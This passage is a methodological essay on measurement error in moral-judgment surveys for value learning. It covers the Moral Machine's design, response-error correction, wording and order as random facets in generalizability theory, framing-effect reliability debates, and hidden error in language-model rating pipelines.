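The best-known conjoint experiment on moral questions is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, the car must kill one of two groups of one to five characters. A session has one entirely random dilemma and two each on species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The program also randomises which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, and people also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

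Many other features of the task were the same for every user. Users saw pictures, and got a written description only if they clicked for it. They answered a single question, "What should the self-driving car do?", by choosing between two certain outcomes. Each type of character was always depicted the same way. The published effect of social status, for instance, compares executives with homeless people, so it includes anything else those characters bring to mind.

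Awad and colleagues checked some of the presentation effects and found that the AMCEs were similar at all 13 places in a session and on both sides of the screen. The AMCEs were larger among users who had opened the written descriptions, so Awad and colleagues concluded that ambiguous pictures had not inflated the main results. But users chose whether to open the descriptions, and those who did may have been more careful people. Showing the descriptions to a random half of users would have settled this.

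Researchers now compare language models with humans using the nine AMCEs. For example, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured how far several models' AMCEs were from the human ones in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. Any effect the website's format had on the human answers carries over into these comparisons.

### Allowing equal treatment

The forced choice between two outcomes was the most disputed of the fixed features. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in the US and UK how self-driving cars should be programmed, one feature at a time. A random half had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the two groups equally. Of the people forced to choose, 87.7% chose to save women, but 97.9% of those offered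 equal treatment chose that instead.

Because the equality option didn't mention killing, Bigman and Gray ran a second study in which that option had the car decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), though 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law over those who break it. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, to one that also considers age, gender and status.

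In a 2020 reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the equality option was worded attractively, since the same policy could be described as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that the less flattering wording in the second study had already cut support for equality by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. They also reported data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The sliders showed most of the same strong preferences as the original choices, including those for sparing the young and the law-abiding. Equality was the most common setting for several features on which the original preferences had been weak, such as gender and fitness. The two measures clearly conflicted only on social status, where the choices favoured high-status characters and the sliders favoured equality.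 However, each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices.

These results can be reconciled, because a person can think that a car should ignore gender and still save the woman when forced to choose between a man and a woman. In the forced choice, people answer whom to save. With the third option, they answer whether the car should consider gender at all, so adding that option changes the question as well as the answer format. A learner meant to write policy for cars needs the answer to the second question, but the Moral Machine gave people no direct way to provide it. They could only try to ignore gender and decide each dilemma on its other features.

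The 16 to 27 points look more like a true wording effect, because both versions of the option describe a car that ignores personal features. But they come from comparing two studies with different samples. A cleaner test would randomise both the wording of the equality option and whether it appears, within one sample.

### Correcting for response error

People also misread tables or click carelessly, so some of their answers don't match their preferences. These errors don't average out in a yes-or-no choice, because an error can only switch an answer to the opposite one. Clayton and colleagues measure the errors by repeating the first task at the end of the survey with the left and right profiles swapped.

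Suppose each answer flips with probability t, independently of the other answer. The two answers agree if neither flips or both do, so

agreement = (1 − t)² + t²

If a share p of people truly prefer an option, the share who choose it is

(1 − t)p + t(1 − p) = t + (1 − 2t)p

Subtracting one such share from another cancels the standalone t, so the observed effect equals the true effect multiplied by 1 − 2t. Dividing the observed effect by that factor recovers the true effect. With 75% agreement, t is about 0.15 and the factor is about 0.71, so an observed effect of 22 points is corrected to 31.

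Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published political conjoint studies and found agreement of 73.0% to 80.7%, which implies the true effects are roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times the observed ones. The correction never reverses an overall AMCE, but it can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose an attribute has an observed effect of 20 points in a group with 80% agreement and 18 points in a group with 70% agreement. The corrected effects are about 26 and 28, so the second group has the stronger preference. In the eight replications, about 5% of the differences between groups changed sign.

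The correction has several weak points when the choices are moral:

- It requires errors to be unrelated to preferences. Clayton and colleagues found little sign that reliability depended on the profiles in a pair, although it did vary between kinds of people. But the link between trade-offs and changed answers in the kidney survey suggests that hard moral choices may need their own estimates of t.
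- It requires the two answers to be independent, given the preference. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, agreement is too high and the correction too small. None of Clayton and colleagues' 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition, but a memorable dilemma about a man on a footbridge is easier to recognise than a table of attributes.
- It assumes that everyone has a definite preference. Agreement of 75% could also arise if half the respondents never erred and the other half had no view and tossed a coin. The observed effect would then be half of the effect among people with a view. The formula would raise it to 71% of that effect, which is neither the right answer for those people nor the right answer for the whole sample.
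- It applies only to a choice between two options. Ratings and rankings need a different model of error.

Most importantly for value learning, the correction does not remove framing effects. Both showings of the task use the same wording, so wording that sways a person the first time will usually sway them again, and the formula counts the result as a preference. In the invented survey, the correction would raise the 12-point wording effect to 17 points. By contrast, someone who always picks the left-hand profile changes their answer after the swap, so the formula counts that habit as error.

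A modified version of the repeated task could measure the effect of wording on individuals. A random half of respondents would see the same wording again, and the other half would see the alternative. Suppose agreement is 75% in the first half and 65% in the second. If a share f of people truly favour different options under the two wordings, and errors are equally common under both, then

0.65 = 0.75(1 − f) + 0.25f

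which gives f = 0.20. About a fifth of respondents would hold a preference that depends on the wording, and the rest of the disagreement would be ordinary error. This also catches reversals that cancel in the average, when the new wording pushes some people towards an option and others away from it.

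## Splitting the variation among people, cases, wordings and orders

A factorial design estimates the effects of the particular wordings the researcher wrote. Value learning usually needs more, because the system will be applied to cases described in words that nobody tested. To learn how well a result would hold under other wordings, the researcher has to treat the tested wordings as a sample, as researchers already do with respondents, and estimate how much verdicts vary across wordings.

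### Fixed and random effects

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, introduce the problem with an example about cat food. A tester compares two recipes for 28 days, serving one in the morning and the other in the evening, and records 56 meals from only seven cats. The apparent difference between the recipes is weaker evidence about cats in general than it would be if the meals came from 56 cats, because each cat has its own appetite and tastes.

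In 1973, Clark pointed out that words and sentences, like people, have idiosyncrasies. If a study tests 20 nouns and 20 verbs on 100 people and averages over the words, its results apply to those 40 words. Generalizing to other nouns and verbs requires accounting for variation among words, which the usual tests did not do. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that such tests could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. By this reasoning, a study with 10,000 verdicts on one wording can't show whether its results hold for other wordings.

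Statisticians treat a variable as fixed if its levels are the only ones of interest, and as random if its levels stand in for others that the researcher could have drawn. A mixed-effects model contains both kinds. For person p judging case c in wording w, it can take this form:

Y = m + C(c) + W(w) + P(p) + CW(c,w) + CP(c,p) + WP(w,p) + e

This is the simple model of a verdict with W (wording) in place of F (framing), no order term, and the single interaction term split up. CW is the extra shift that a wording produces in one case, CP is a person's particular view of one case, and WP is how much more or less a person reacts to a wording than others do. The analyst treats the average m as fixed and every other term as a draw from a distribution with a mean of zero, then estimates the variances of those distributions, Vc, Vw, Vp, Vcw, Vcp, Vwp and Ve. The random effects are "crossed", meaning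 that any person could judge any case in any wording.

Researchers often include P but leave out terms such as WP, which allows people to differ in severity but not in how they react to wording. Barr and colleagues call terms like P random intercepts and terms like WP random slopes. They found that leaving out slopes that exist in the population can produce extremely high false-positive rates.

Adding respondents doesn't make up for having too few stimuli. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) plots the chance of detecting a medium-sized effect in studies with 8 or 32 stimuli. As the number of participants rises into the thousands, that chance levels off, in some cases far below certainty. The ceiling depends on the size of the effect, the number of stimuli and how much the stimuli vary. In one field the paper mentions, the average study had 80 participants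 and only 12 stimuli.

Moral psychology has the same weakness. Theriault and Young (2018), in *Not as distinct as you think*, object to the well-known finding that people regard moral claims as almost as objective as factual ones. The original studies averaged over a few claims about acts such as robbery and firing into a crowd, so in their view the statistics supported conclusions only about those claims. When they had people rate 24 moral claims of their own and 22 adapted from a standard questionnaire, the ratings placed the claims closer to preferences than to facts. They also changed the answer format, so the choice of claims may not explain the whole difference. They leave aside how to draw a random sample of moral claims, a problem that is just as hard for wordings.

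### How well a study measures its cases

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, uses these variances to work out how dependable a measurement is and how to improve it. A facet is a source of variation whose conditions the researcher samples. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives the example of a writing test in which several raters mark each person's essays on several topics. The test measures people, and the facets are topics and raters. Value learning instead measures cases, and the facets are people and wordings.

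Suppose np people each judge every case in each of nw wordings. The generalizability coefficient is

G = Vc / (Vc + Vcw/nw + Vcp/np + Ve/(nw × np))

Vc is the variation among cases that the researcher wants to measure, and the other terms are error. Each error term shrinks only when the study includes more of whatever causes it. Vw and Vp don't appear because shifts common to every case cancel when the cases are compared. G lies between 0 and 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between the case averages from two such studies with new people and new wordings.

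Take the invented values Vc = 1, Vcw = 0.3, Vcp = 1.2 and Ve = 1.5. People disagree about individual cases much more than wordings do. With 200 people and one wording,

G = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.006 + 0.0075) = 0.76

Nearly all of the error comes from the single wording. Recruiting 2,000 people raises G only to 0.77, and no number of people can raise it any further. Keeping the 200 people and using five wordings gives

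G = 1 / (1 + 0.06 + 0.006 + 0.0015) = 0.94

That design requires each person to judge each case five times, which is tedious and encourages them to repeat their earlier answers. Assigning 40 people to each wording takes a fifth as many judgments and gives 0.93.

A researcher who overlooks the wording facet will not see any of this in the results. Treating the wording as fixed counts Vcw as part of what the study is measuring, which gives the one-wording study a coefficient of 1.3 / 1.3135 = 0.99 and lowers the standard error of a case's average from 0.56 to 0.12. Both pairs of figures are correct, but the 0.99 describes how well the study would agree with a repeat that used the same sentences. In Brennan's example, the coefficient for three topics and two raters is 0.74 if the topics are random and 0.88 if they are fixed. Brennan points out that the higher figure permits no inference about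 other topics. Treating raters as fixed too would make the error zero by definition.

Researchers can treat order as another facet. If everyone judges the cases in the same order, adding more people doesn't remove any effect that order has on a particular case. If each person gets a new random order, the number of orders grows with the number of people. The same method works for wordings when the researcher has a large pool of them and draws one at random for each person.

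A few wordings give only a rough estimate of Vw. With two wordings, the estimate rests on a single difference. Even with five, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of wording effects runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, assuming normally distributed effects and no other error. Vcw is easier to estimate because every case contributes information about it.

### Ranking cases and applying a threshold

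G is the right coefficient for a learner that only needs to know which of two acts people consider worse. A learner that must decide whether an act is permissible has to place it above or below a threshold, and a wording that makes every act sound worse can push some of them across. The error then includes Vw and Vp as well. Brennan calls the resulting coefficient the index of dependability. With Vw = 0.4 and Vp = 0.8 added to the invented values, and Vwp set to zero for simplicity, the two coefficients compare as follows:

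| Design | Ranking cases | Applying a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 people, one wording | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 people, one wording | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 200 people, each judging in all five wordings | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 200 people, 40 for each of five wordings | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The risk of a wrong verdict depends on how close the case is to the threshold. If a case truly lies 0.5 units above it and the errors are normally distributed, the study with 200 people and one wording will put it on the wrong side about 28% of the time. If all 200 people judge it in five wordings, that falls to about 10%. For a case that truly lies 2 units above the threshold, the study with one wording will give the wrong verdict about 1% of the time.

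Ranking loses its advantage if no wording appears in more than one case. Then W doesn't cancel when the researcher compares cases, and the analysis can't separate Vw from Vcw. With 200 people and one wording per case, G falls from 0.76 to 0.58. This is a good reason to use the same wordings for every case where the subject matter allows it.

### Where zero lies

Applying a threshold also requires a zero point, which the data don't supply. For the act in the invented survey, with approval in log odds, the model has two equations and three unknowns:

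m + W(saving) = +0.85

m + W(killing) = −0.62

Adding 1 to m and subtracting 1 from both wording effects doesn't change the model's predictions. To get a single answer, the analyst has to add an identification constraint, an extra equation that the data can't test.

- If the wording effects must sum to zero, m is +0.11, which corresponds to about 53% approval. Most people approve of the act.
- If the killing description is the baseline, its effect is zero and m is −0.62. Most people disapprove, and the saving description makes the act look better than it is.
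- If the saving description is the baseline, m is +0.85, and the killing description makes the act look worse than it is.

Averaging over framings and choosing a canonical description are therefore two identification constraints. They fit the survey equally well but give different answers about whether the act is permissible. An analyst can choose between them without noticing. The statistics program R uses the alphabetically first level as the baseline by default, so an analyst who labels the descriptions "killing" and "saving" and accepts the defaults will have "killing" as the baseline and get −0.62.

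The choice of coding also affects other parts of the model. Judd and colleagues note that if an analyst codes one condition as zero, the variance of people's intercepts describes how much people differ in that condition, not how much they differ overall. When wording interacts with the case, the coding changes the estimated difference between cases. In the crossed trolley design, the estimated effect of the means of harm would be 14 points with the "kill" question as the baseline, 30 points with the "save" question, and 22 points with a sum-to-zero constraint.

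Treating wordings as random replaces the constraint with an assumption that wording effects average zero over the whole pool the wordings came from. This makes m the average over that pool, so it still depends on a choice of wordings. If the pool had three killing descriptions for every saving description, m would be about −0.25. Brennan says that the investigator decides which conditions belong in the pool, and that another investigator may reasonably have no interest in the result.

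### How much the choice of materials matters

Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, measured how much results depend on who writes the materials. They took five research questions, mostly about moral judgment, such as whether people think better of someone who keeps working without needing the money. For each question, one unpublished study had supported a particular answer. Fifteen teams, up to 13 per question, designed online studies without being told those answers. This produced 64 sets of materials, including the originals. The organisers randomly assigned 7,500 people to different versions, then repeated everything with a second sample of 7,500.

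For four of the five questions, different teams' materials gave statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the question with the narrowest range, the estimates ran from 0.37 standard deviations in one direction to 0.26 in the other. When Landy and colleagues combined the results from all the materials, the evidence supported only two of the five original hypotheses. The teams' skill explained almost none of the variation.

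Random assignment rules out differences between participants as the explanation for the spread. But the teams wrote different stories and measures, so the spread includes differences in moral content and is larger than wording alone would produce. However, the organisers recruited teams through their own professional networks and allowed only short online surveys, which they expected to make the materials more alike. For value learning, the result is a strong reason not to rely on one author's set of cases, even for the direction of an effect.

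Changing only the word for the judgment has much smaller effects. *Wording effects in moral judgments* describes a four-adjective experiment in which 740 people rated each vignette from 1 (acceptable) to 9 (unacceptable). Half of them saw "morally" in front of the adjective. The average ratings were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Order mattered more, at least for the trolley cases, whose average rating was 3.73 when the switch case came first and 4.90 when it came last.

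The researchers concluded that it is legitimate to compare studies that use different terms, noting that the wording effects they found, in vignettes about disgusting acts and victimless offences, did not move ratings across the midpoint of the scale. This is true of the averages for each group of vignettes, but not of every vignette. Sloppily eating unconventional food in public averaged 5.52 without the word "morally" and 4.44 with it, on opposite sides of the midpoint of 5. The same change moved the private version only from 2.66 to 2.31. A learner that used the midpoint as its threshold would change its verdict on the public version depending on the wording. That may not be an error, since someone can consistently think that eating this way is inappropriate without thinking it immoral.

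Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, disputed the conclusion that the terms are interchangeable. They analysed ratings from 660 people who judged dilemmas using six terms, with the act described as legal, as illegal or without mention of the law. People judged the act more harshly when asked whether the agent "should" do it or whether it was the "best action" than when asked about wrongness, blame, impermissibility or unacceptability. Legal status affected ratings of impermissibility nearly twice as strongly as the other ratings. Ratings of impermissibility therefore seem to partly reflect judgments about the law, and a learner that pools them with ratings of wrongness will mix legal judgments with moral ones.

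Their results also depended on which random effects the model contained. Adding the choice of term improved the model's fit when they grouped the data by participant, but not when they grouped it by dilemma. They fitted these as separate models, but a single model with crossed effects of people and dilemmas would have suited the question better. The evidence that the terms differ is therefore firmer for these dilemmas than for dilemmas in general.

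### Hidden error in language-model pipelines

Researchers who use language models to rate text face the same problem when they choose a single judge model and a single prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied a crossed mixed-effects model to several rating pipelines, treating items and prompts as random effects and judge models as fixed effects. In ratings of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small, so accurate confidence intervals would be about two to three times as wide.

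The best demonstration uses matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Messing had three judge models score 4,676 matches with five prompts each, and took the average over all judges and prompts as the target. With 100 matches, a 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one prompt contained the target about as often as it should, but with 2,000 matches it did so only 78% of the time. The extra matches narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and prompt, which differed from the target. The same thing happens in the worked example when the number of people rises from 200 to 2,000 and the wording stays the same.

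In the safety data, judges rated whether 141 responses from language models were safe. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and the judges' disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. The average effect of rewording the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%, but differences in how judges reacted to the rewording accounted for 12.4%. These prompts reworded only the instructions to the judge, whereas a framing such as "saves five" changes the description of the case itself, so the small average effect doesn't show that wording hardly matters in moral judgment.

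Messing uses the estimated variances to plan better studies, as in generalizability theory. For the safety data, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%. Because the best allocation differs between tasks, Messing recommends a small pilot study before the main one.

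The method works only if the prompts all measure the same thing, so Messing requires them to have the same task, content and answer format. In an analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, four prompts together explained 2.7% of the variance of the overall score. A fifth had omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses were cut off. If Messing had kept that prompt and marked those responses wrong, the share due to prompts would have been 70%. The decision about which prompts were equivalent affected the estimate far more than anything in the statistical model. Estimating Vw for moral cases requires the same kind of decision about which descriptions are equivalent.

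Averaging also can't remove an error that all the conditions share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. Much of the rest was common to all the models, and combining their ratings made the match with learning worse. If every wording in a moral survey's pool tells the story from the agent's point of view, Vw will not include any effect of that choice, and the coefficients will look just as good as if the choice had no effect.

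## How much of human moral judgment survives reframing

Variance components measure how much verdicts vary with wording across a set of cases. They don't show how many people would change their answer, or whether people would still rank the same act as worse. A study that measures one of these may provide little evidence about the others.

### Three measures of a framing effect

Suppose ten people rate three acts from 1 (clearly wrong) to 7 (clearly right) under two framings, and a rating above 4 counts as approval.

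| Act | First framing | Second framing | Shift in average | People who flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | All give 7 | All give 5 | −2 | 0 |
| B | Five give 6, five give 2 | The same people swap ratings | 0 | 10 |
| C | All give 6 | All give 6 | 0 | 0 |

Act A has a large average shift but no flips, while everyone flips on Act B even though its average stays the same. The ranking can change independently of both. A ranks above C under the first framing and below it under the second, yet nobody flips on either act. A framing that lowered every rating by two points would flip everyone who had given a 5 but preserve the ranking.

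Most experiments show each person only one framing, so they can only set limits on how many people would change their verdict under the other. In the invented survey, 70% of one group approved of the act when told it "saves five", and 35% of the other group approved when told it "kills one". At least 35% of people, the difference between the groups, must therefore give different verdicts under the two descriptions. The figure could be as high as 95%, if 65% approve only of saving, 30% approve only of killing and 5% approve of both.

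### The average effect

McDonald and colleagues pooled 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, on valence framing, which means describing the same options by their good outcomes (lives saved) or their bad ones (lives lost). In studies that showed different framings to different people, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. But small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and many published results were right at the threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers added 93 hypothetical results to stand in for the missing ones, the estimate fell to 0.22. This figure is rough because the correction assumes that the results in a complete literature would be spread symmetrically around their average.

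Such a shift changes more verdicts when people are closely divided on a case. If ratings follow a normal distribution and the case divides people evenly, a shift of 0.50 moves approval by about 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%, and a shift of 0.22 moves it by about 9. If the average rating is two standard deviations from the cut-off, the same shifts move approval by about 3 points and 1 point.

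The effects also varied a lot between studies. About 80% of the variation in results reflected real differences rather than sampling error, and the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.32. With an average of 0.50, most true effects would fall between about −0.1 and 1.1, so a learner can't correct for "lives lost" wording by subtracting a standard amount.

The moderators that McDonald and colleagues tested explain little of this. The original disease problem gave a somewhat larger effect (0.55) than the other scenarios (0.46). The effect did not differ significantly between scenarios with and without lives at stake, between students and other people, or between online and laboratory studies. The evidence also covers a narrow range of scenarios, because 207 of the 243 effect sizes came from the disease problem or a modified version of it.

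### The dispute over reliability

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects undermine moral intuitions. If people give contrary verdicts on morally equivalent cases, at least one verdict is wrong. This happens in many circumstances, and we ought to know it. He concludes that we aren't justified in trusting our intuitions in those circumstances unless we can support them by inference from other beliefs. He suggests that a belief is unjustified if it's reasonable to put its chance of error as high as 45%.

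Demaree-Cotton replies that framing effects make moral judgments unreliable only if framing is likely enough to determine the verdict. She estimates that chance from the difference between groups shown different framings. If 90% of people call an act right under one framing and 20% do under another, she puts the chance that framing determined a random person's verdict at 70%. Across 30 statistically significant effects, the average difference was about 20 points, so she estimates that about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same under the other framing. She considers this reliable enough to give moral judgments an initial justification that later evidence could defeat.

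McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between groups isn't the chance that framing determines a random person's judgment. The limits above support this objection, because 80% is the largest share of stable judgments that the data allow, and it is correct only if nobody moves against the general trend. For example, Demaree-Cotton treats the footbridge case as immune to order effects because 46% approved of pushing in one order and 48% in the other, but with those figures, anywhere from 2% to 94% of people could be flipping. On the other hand, averaging only the significant effects makes the typical difference look larger than it is.

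The two reviews also cover different framings. Of Demaree-Cotton's 30 effects, 26 are order effects and the other four change the agent from "you" to a named person. She leaves out the original disease problem because its participants say which programme they favour, not what is morally right. Her 80% is therefore not directly comparable with McDonald and colleagues' 0.50.

Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less for everyday moral questions, since most of the experiments used strange dilemmas about which people have no strong attitudes. This is plausible, though expertise doesn't seem to protect people in the same way. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no reduction in framing or order effects among philosophers who specialised in the issues being tested. Demaree-Cotton also considers the worry that several framings might act at once outside the laboratory. If three independent framings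 each had a 20% chance of changing a verdict, there would be a 49% chance that at least one would change it. She knew of no experiment that had tested how such framings combine.

Even an exact flip rate wouldn't settle how reliable people are because, as Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?*, people can be consistently wrong. If every case has a correct yes-or-no verdict, someone who flips is right under exactly one of the two framings. A flip rate of 20% therefore implies an average error rate of at least 10%, but it could be as high as 90% if everyone who doesn't flip is wrong. Value learning usually has the more modest aim of finding out what moral views people hold. For that purpose, a 20% flip rate matters little when 85% of people approve of an act under each framing, because the majority verdict stays the same, but when people are split 55 to 45, a small imbalance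 among the flips can reverse the majority.

Andow mainly argues that framing can change the strength of a judgment without changing its direction. Two people may agree that benefit fraud is wrong and that the state should support disabled people. If one feels strongly about fraud and the other about support, they will probably design different benefits systems. He cites an experiment in which a trolley case with a trapdoor averaged 3.24 in one order and 2.12 in the other on a six-point scale, both below the midpoint of 3.5. But the share of people who said the agent shouldn't act also rose, from 52% to 80%, so the example doesn't isolate a change in strength. His point still holds in principle, as act A in the table shows.

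His remedy is for philosophers to use the direction of their intuitions and ignore their strength. A learner could do the same by recording only yes-or-no answers. It would then have to infer strength from how often people say yes, and framing affects those frequencies too.

### Whether the ranking survives

The trapdoor case comes from a study by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, which Demaree-Cotton includes in her review. People judged five versions of the trolley problem, starting either with the one people find most agreeable or with the one they find least agreeable. These are the percentages who said that the agent shouldn't act:

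| Case | Most agreeable first | Least agreeable first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | 32% | 68% |
| Run over | 32% | 72% |
| Redirect | 40% | 72% |
| Trapdoor | 52% | 80% |
| Footbridge | 76% | 80% |

The majority verdict flips in three of the five cases, but the ranking of the cases stays the same. The distances between cases are much less stable, with the gap between the switch and footbridge cases shrinking from 44 points to 12. With only 25 people in each order, one person accounts for 4 points, so the finer details of the ranking mean little. Still, a learner that needed only a rough ranking would do much better here than one that needed to know which acts are permissible.

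Rankings can reverse when two considerations conflict. *Moral preference reversals*, by Rebekah Sager and others, reports six studies with 719 people in total. When people judged acts separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. When they judged the two acts together, the ranking reversed, even when the same people did both tasks. One explanation is that people can't easily tell whether a number of lives is large without another number to compare it with. If so, the joint judgment is better informed, and a learner shouldn't give the two rankings equal weight.

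The task can also change people's moral judgments, even when the cases stay the same. Landy (2023) had 134 undergraduates attend two sessions about two weeks apart. Choosing between acts and rating them gave almost the same results, but a matching task, in which people typically supply the value that would make two options equal, gave very different ones (a difference of 0.81 standard deviations).

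### The same person, twice

To count how many people change their judgment, a researcher has to show both framings to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of framing effect this way in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They argue that comparing groups can't give an accurate estimate of how far framing changes judgments, and they conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Testing the same people twice also reveals changes against the trend, which cancel out in a comparison of groups. However, someone who recognises the second version may repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

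*Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports a larger experiment of this kind. In its main study, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, and 62% of the paired answers differed. That figure includes differences of a single point, so it isn't the rate at which judgments flipped. The average difference was about one point per pair.

When the participants judged the cases again, they fully resolved 46% of their inconsistencies. Those who saw both cases on one screen reduced their inconsistency by 38% on average, compared with 23% for those who saw them separately again. Some inconsistent pairs would have become consistent by chance, but participants were randomly assigned to the two conditions, so chance doesn't explain the advantage of seeing both cases together. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they were consistent raised the reduction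 to 48%, which was not significantly different from 38%. A learner could therefore collect verdicts after people have compared both descriptions, but it would still have to handle the 30% of inconsistencies that didn't change at all.

### The noise floor

People also change their answers when the framing stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. The order and wording were the same both times, except for the characters' names. On average, 49% of people changed their rating of a dilemma and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma).

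More than half of the participants crossed the midpoint at least once, but only about 5% did so on three or more dilemmas. Most of these crossings don't look like considered changes of mind. People who changed their verdict in the second session were more likely than others to change it in a third, and only 19% of the first round of crossings came from people who said they had reconsidered a dilemma.

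If 49% of ratings change when people rate the same dilemma again a week later, ordinary noise could account for much of the inconsistency between equivalent cases reflected in the 62% figure. The two studies used different cases, scales and delays, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give the effect of framing.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured the noise in choices like those used for value learning. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, and some pairs appeared in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer on controversial pairs about 10–18% of the time. In the larger of the two studies, which analysed 52 people, they did so on uncontroversial pairs no more than 1% of the time.

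The usual answer here is the one the person gave more often, so the rate of departing from it is lower than the chance that two of their answers differ. Someone who picks patient A in eight showings out of ten departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but two of their answers chosen at random differ 36% of the time. Given the averages and spreads in the larger study, two random answers from the same person to a controversial pair would differ about 20% of the time. This is the better figure to compare with results from a framing experiment that asks each person twice.

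Suppose 32% of people change their verdict when the wording changes between two sessions, and 20% change it when the wording stays the same. By the same calculation as for the repeated conjoint task, about a fifth of people, not 32%, have a preference that depends on the wording. If only 20% had changed their verdict under the new wording, the experiment would have given no evidence of a framing effect. On an uncontroversial pair, where almost nobody changes their answer when the wording stays the same, a flip rate of 5% would be strong evidence of one. The flip rate under unchanged wording therefore has to be measured separately for each case. Comparisons between groups don't need this adjustment, because random errors shrink a difference between groups rather than create one, so they can't explain the 20-point difference that Demaree-Cotton reports.

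In the studies by Boerstler and colleagues, as in the survey by Keswani and colleagues, the position of the patients and the order of their features changed from one showing to the next. The Boerstler studies therefore can't show how much of the instability is due to presentation order and how much to the passage of time. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to repeat a random half of the pairs in exactly the same layout.

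### What a learner can rely on

Lopsided verdicts are the most likely to survive reframing. In one pair, both patients would gain ten years of life, but the first had waited seven years for a kidney and the second had waited one. The first patient also had a healthier weight and would be able to work longer hours, and received 99.5% of the choices. This shows that the verdict survives changes of layout and the passage of time. It doesn't test changes of wording, but a typical valence effect would move few verdicts on a case so far from an even split. Rough rankings of clearly different cases are also fairly likely to survive.

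Reframing can reverse narrow majorities. In one controversial pair, patient A received 52.9% of the choices. Random changes of mind would mostly cancel in a large sample, but a wording effect of 3 points in the other direction would reverse the majority. Reframing can also change the sizes of the gaps between cases, and rankings that depend on weighing one consideration against another.

A learner that kept only the verdicts that survive would lose much of the information it needs. Boerstler and colleagues found that people's choices were least stable when their own weights on the features made the two patients nearly equal. Those close calls are also the most informative about the weights. If someone prefers a patient who is better in every respect, that choice reveals almost nothing about how they trade years of life against years of waiting.

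In the larger kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Models trained on an artificial respondent who always followed the same rule agreed 88.6% of the time, so limited data explains only part of the disagreement between one person's sessions. A model trained on one session can therefore be right about the easy cases and still be wrong about the person's priorities in the hard ones, either because the questions were poor or because the person has no settled view.

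## Order effects and the carryover from one judgment to the next

Order effects in moral judgment may occur because an earlier judgment changes the view that the next question measures, an influence called carryover. Similarly, checking a tyre's pressure lets out a little air, so the next reading is slightly lower. Unlike carryover, wording is part of the question, so a researcher can think of it as shifting the answer without changing the person's view. A language model that gets each case in a fresh conversation has no earlier judgment to carry over, though the order of the printed answer options can still sway it.

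Carryover can make two answers more alike or more different. The survey experiment *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* calls these assimilation and contrast effects. Someone who has just refused to push a man off a footbridge may also refuse to divert the trolley, to be consistent. Someone who has just read about a fair lottery may judge an unfair choice of victim more harshly. Many pairs of questions show neither effect. For example, in *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) asked 874 members of a German online panel two questions about political solidarity and found no order effect.

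### A carryover model

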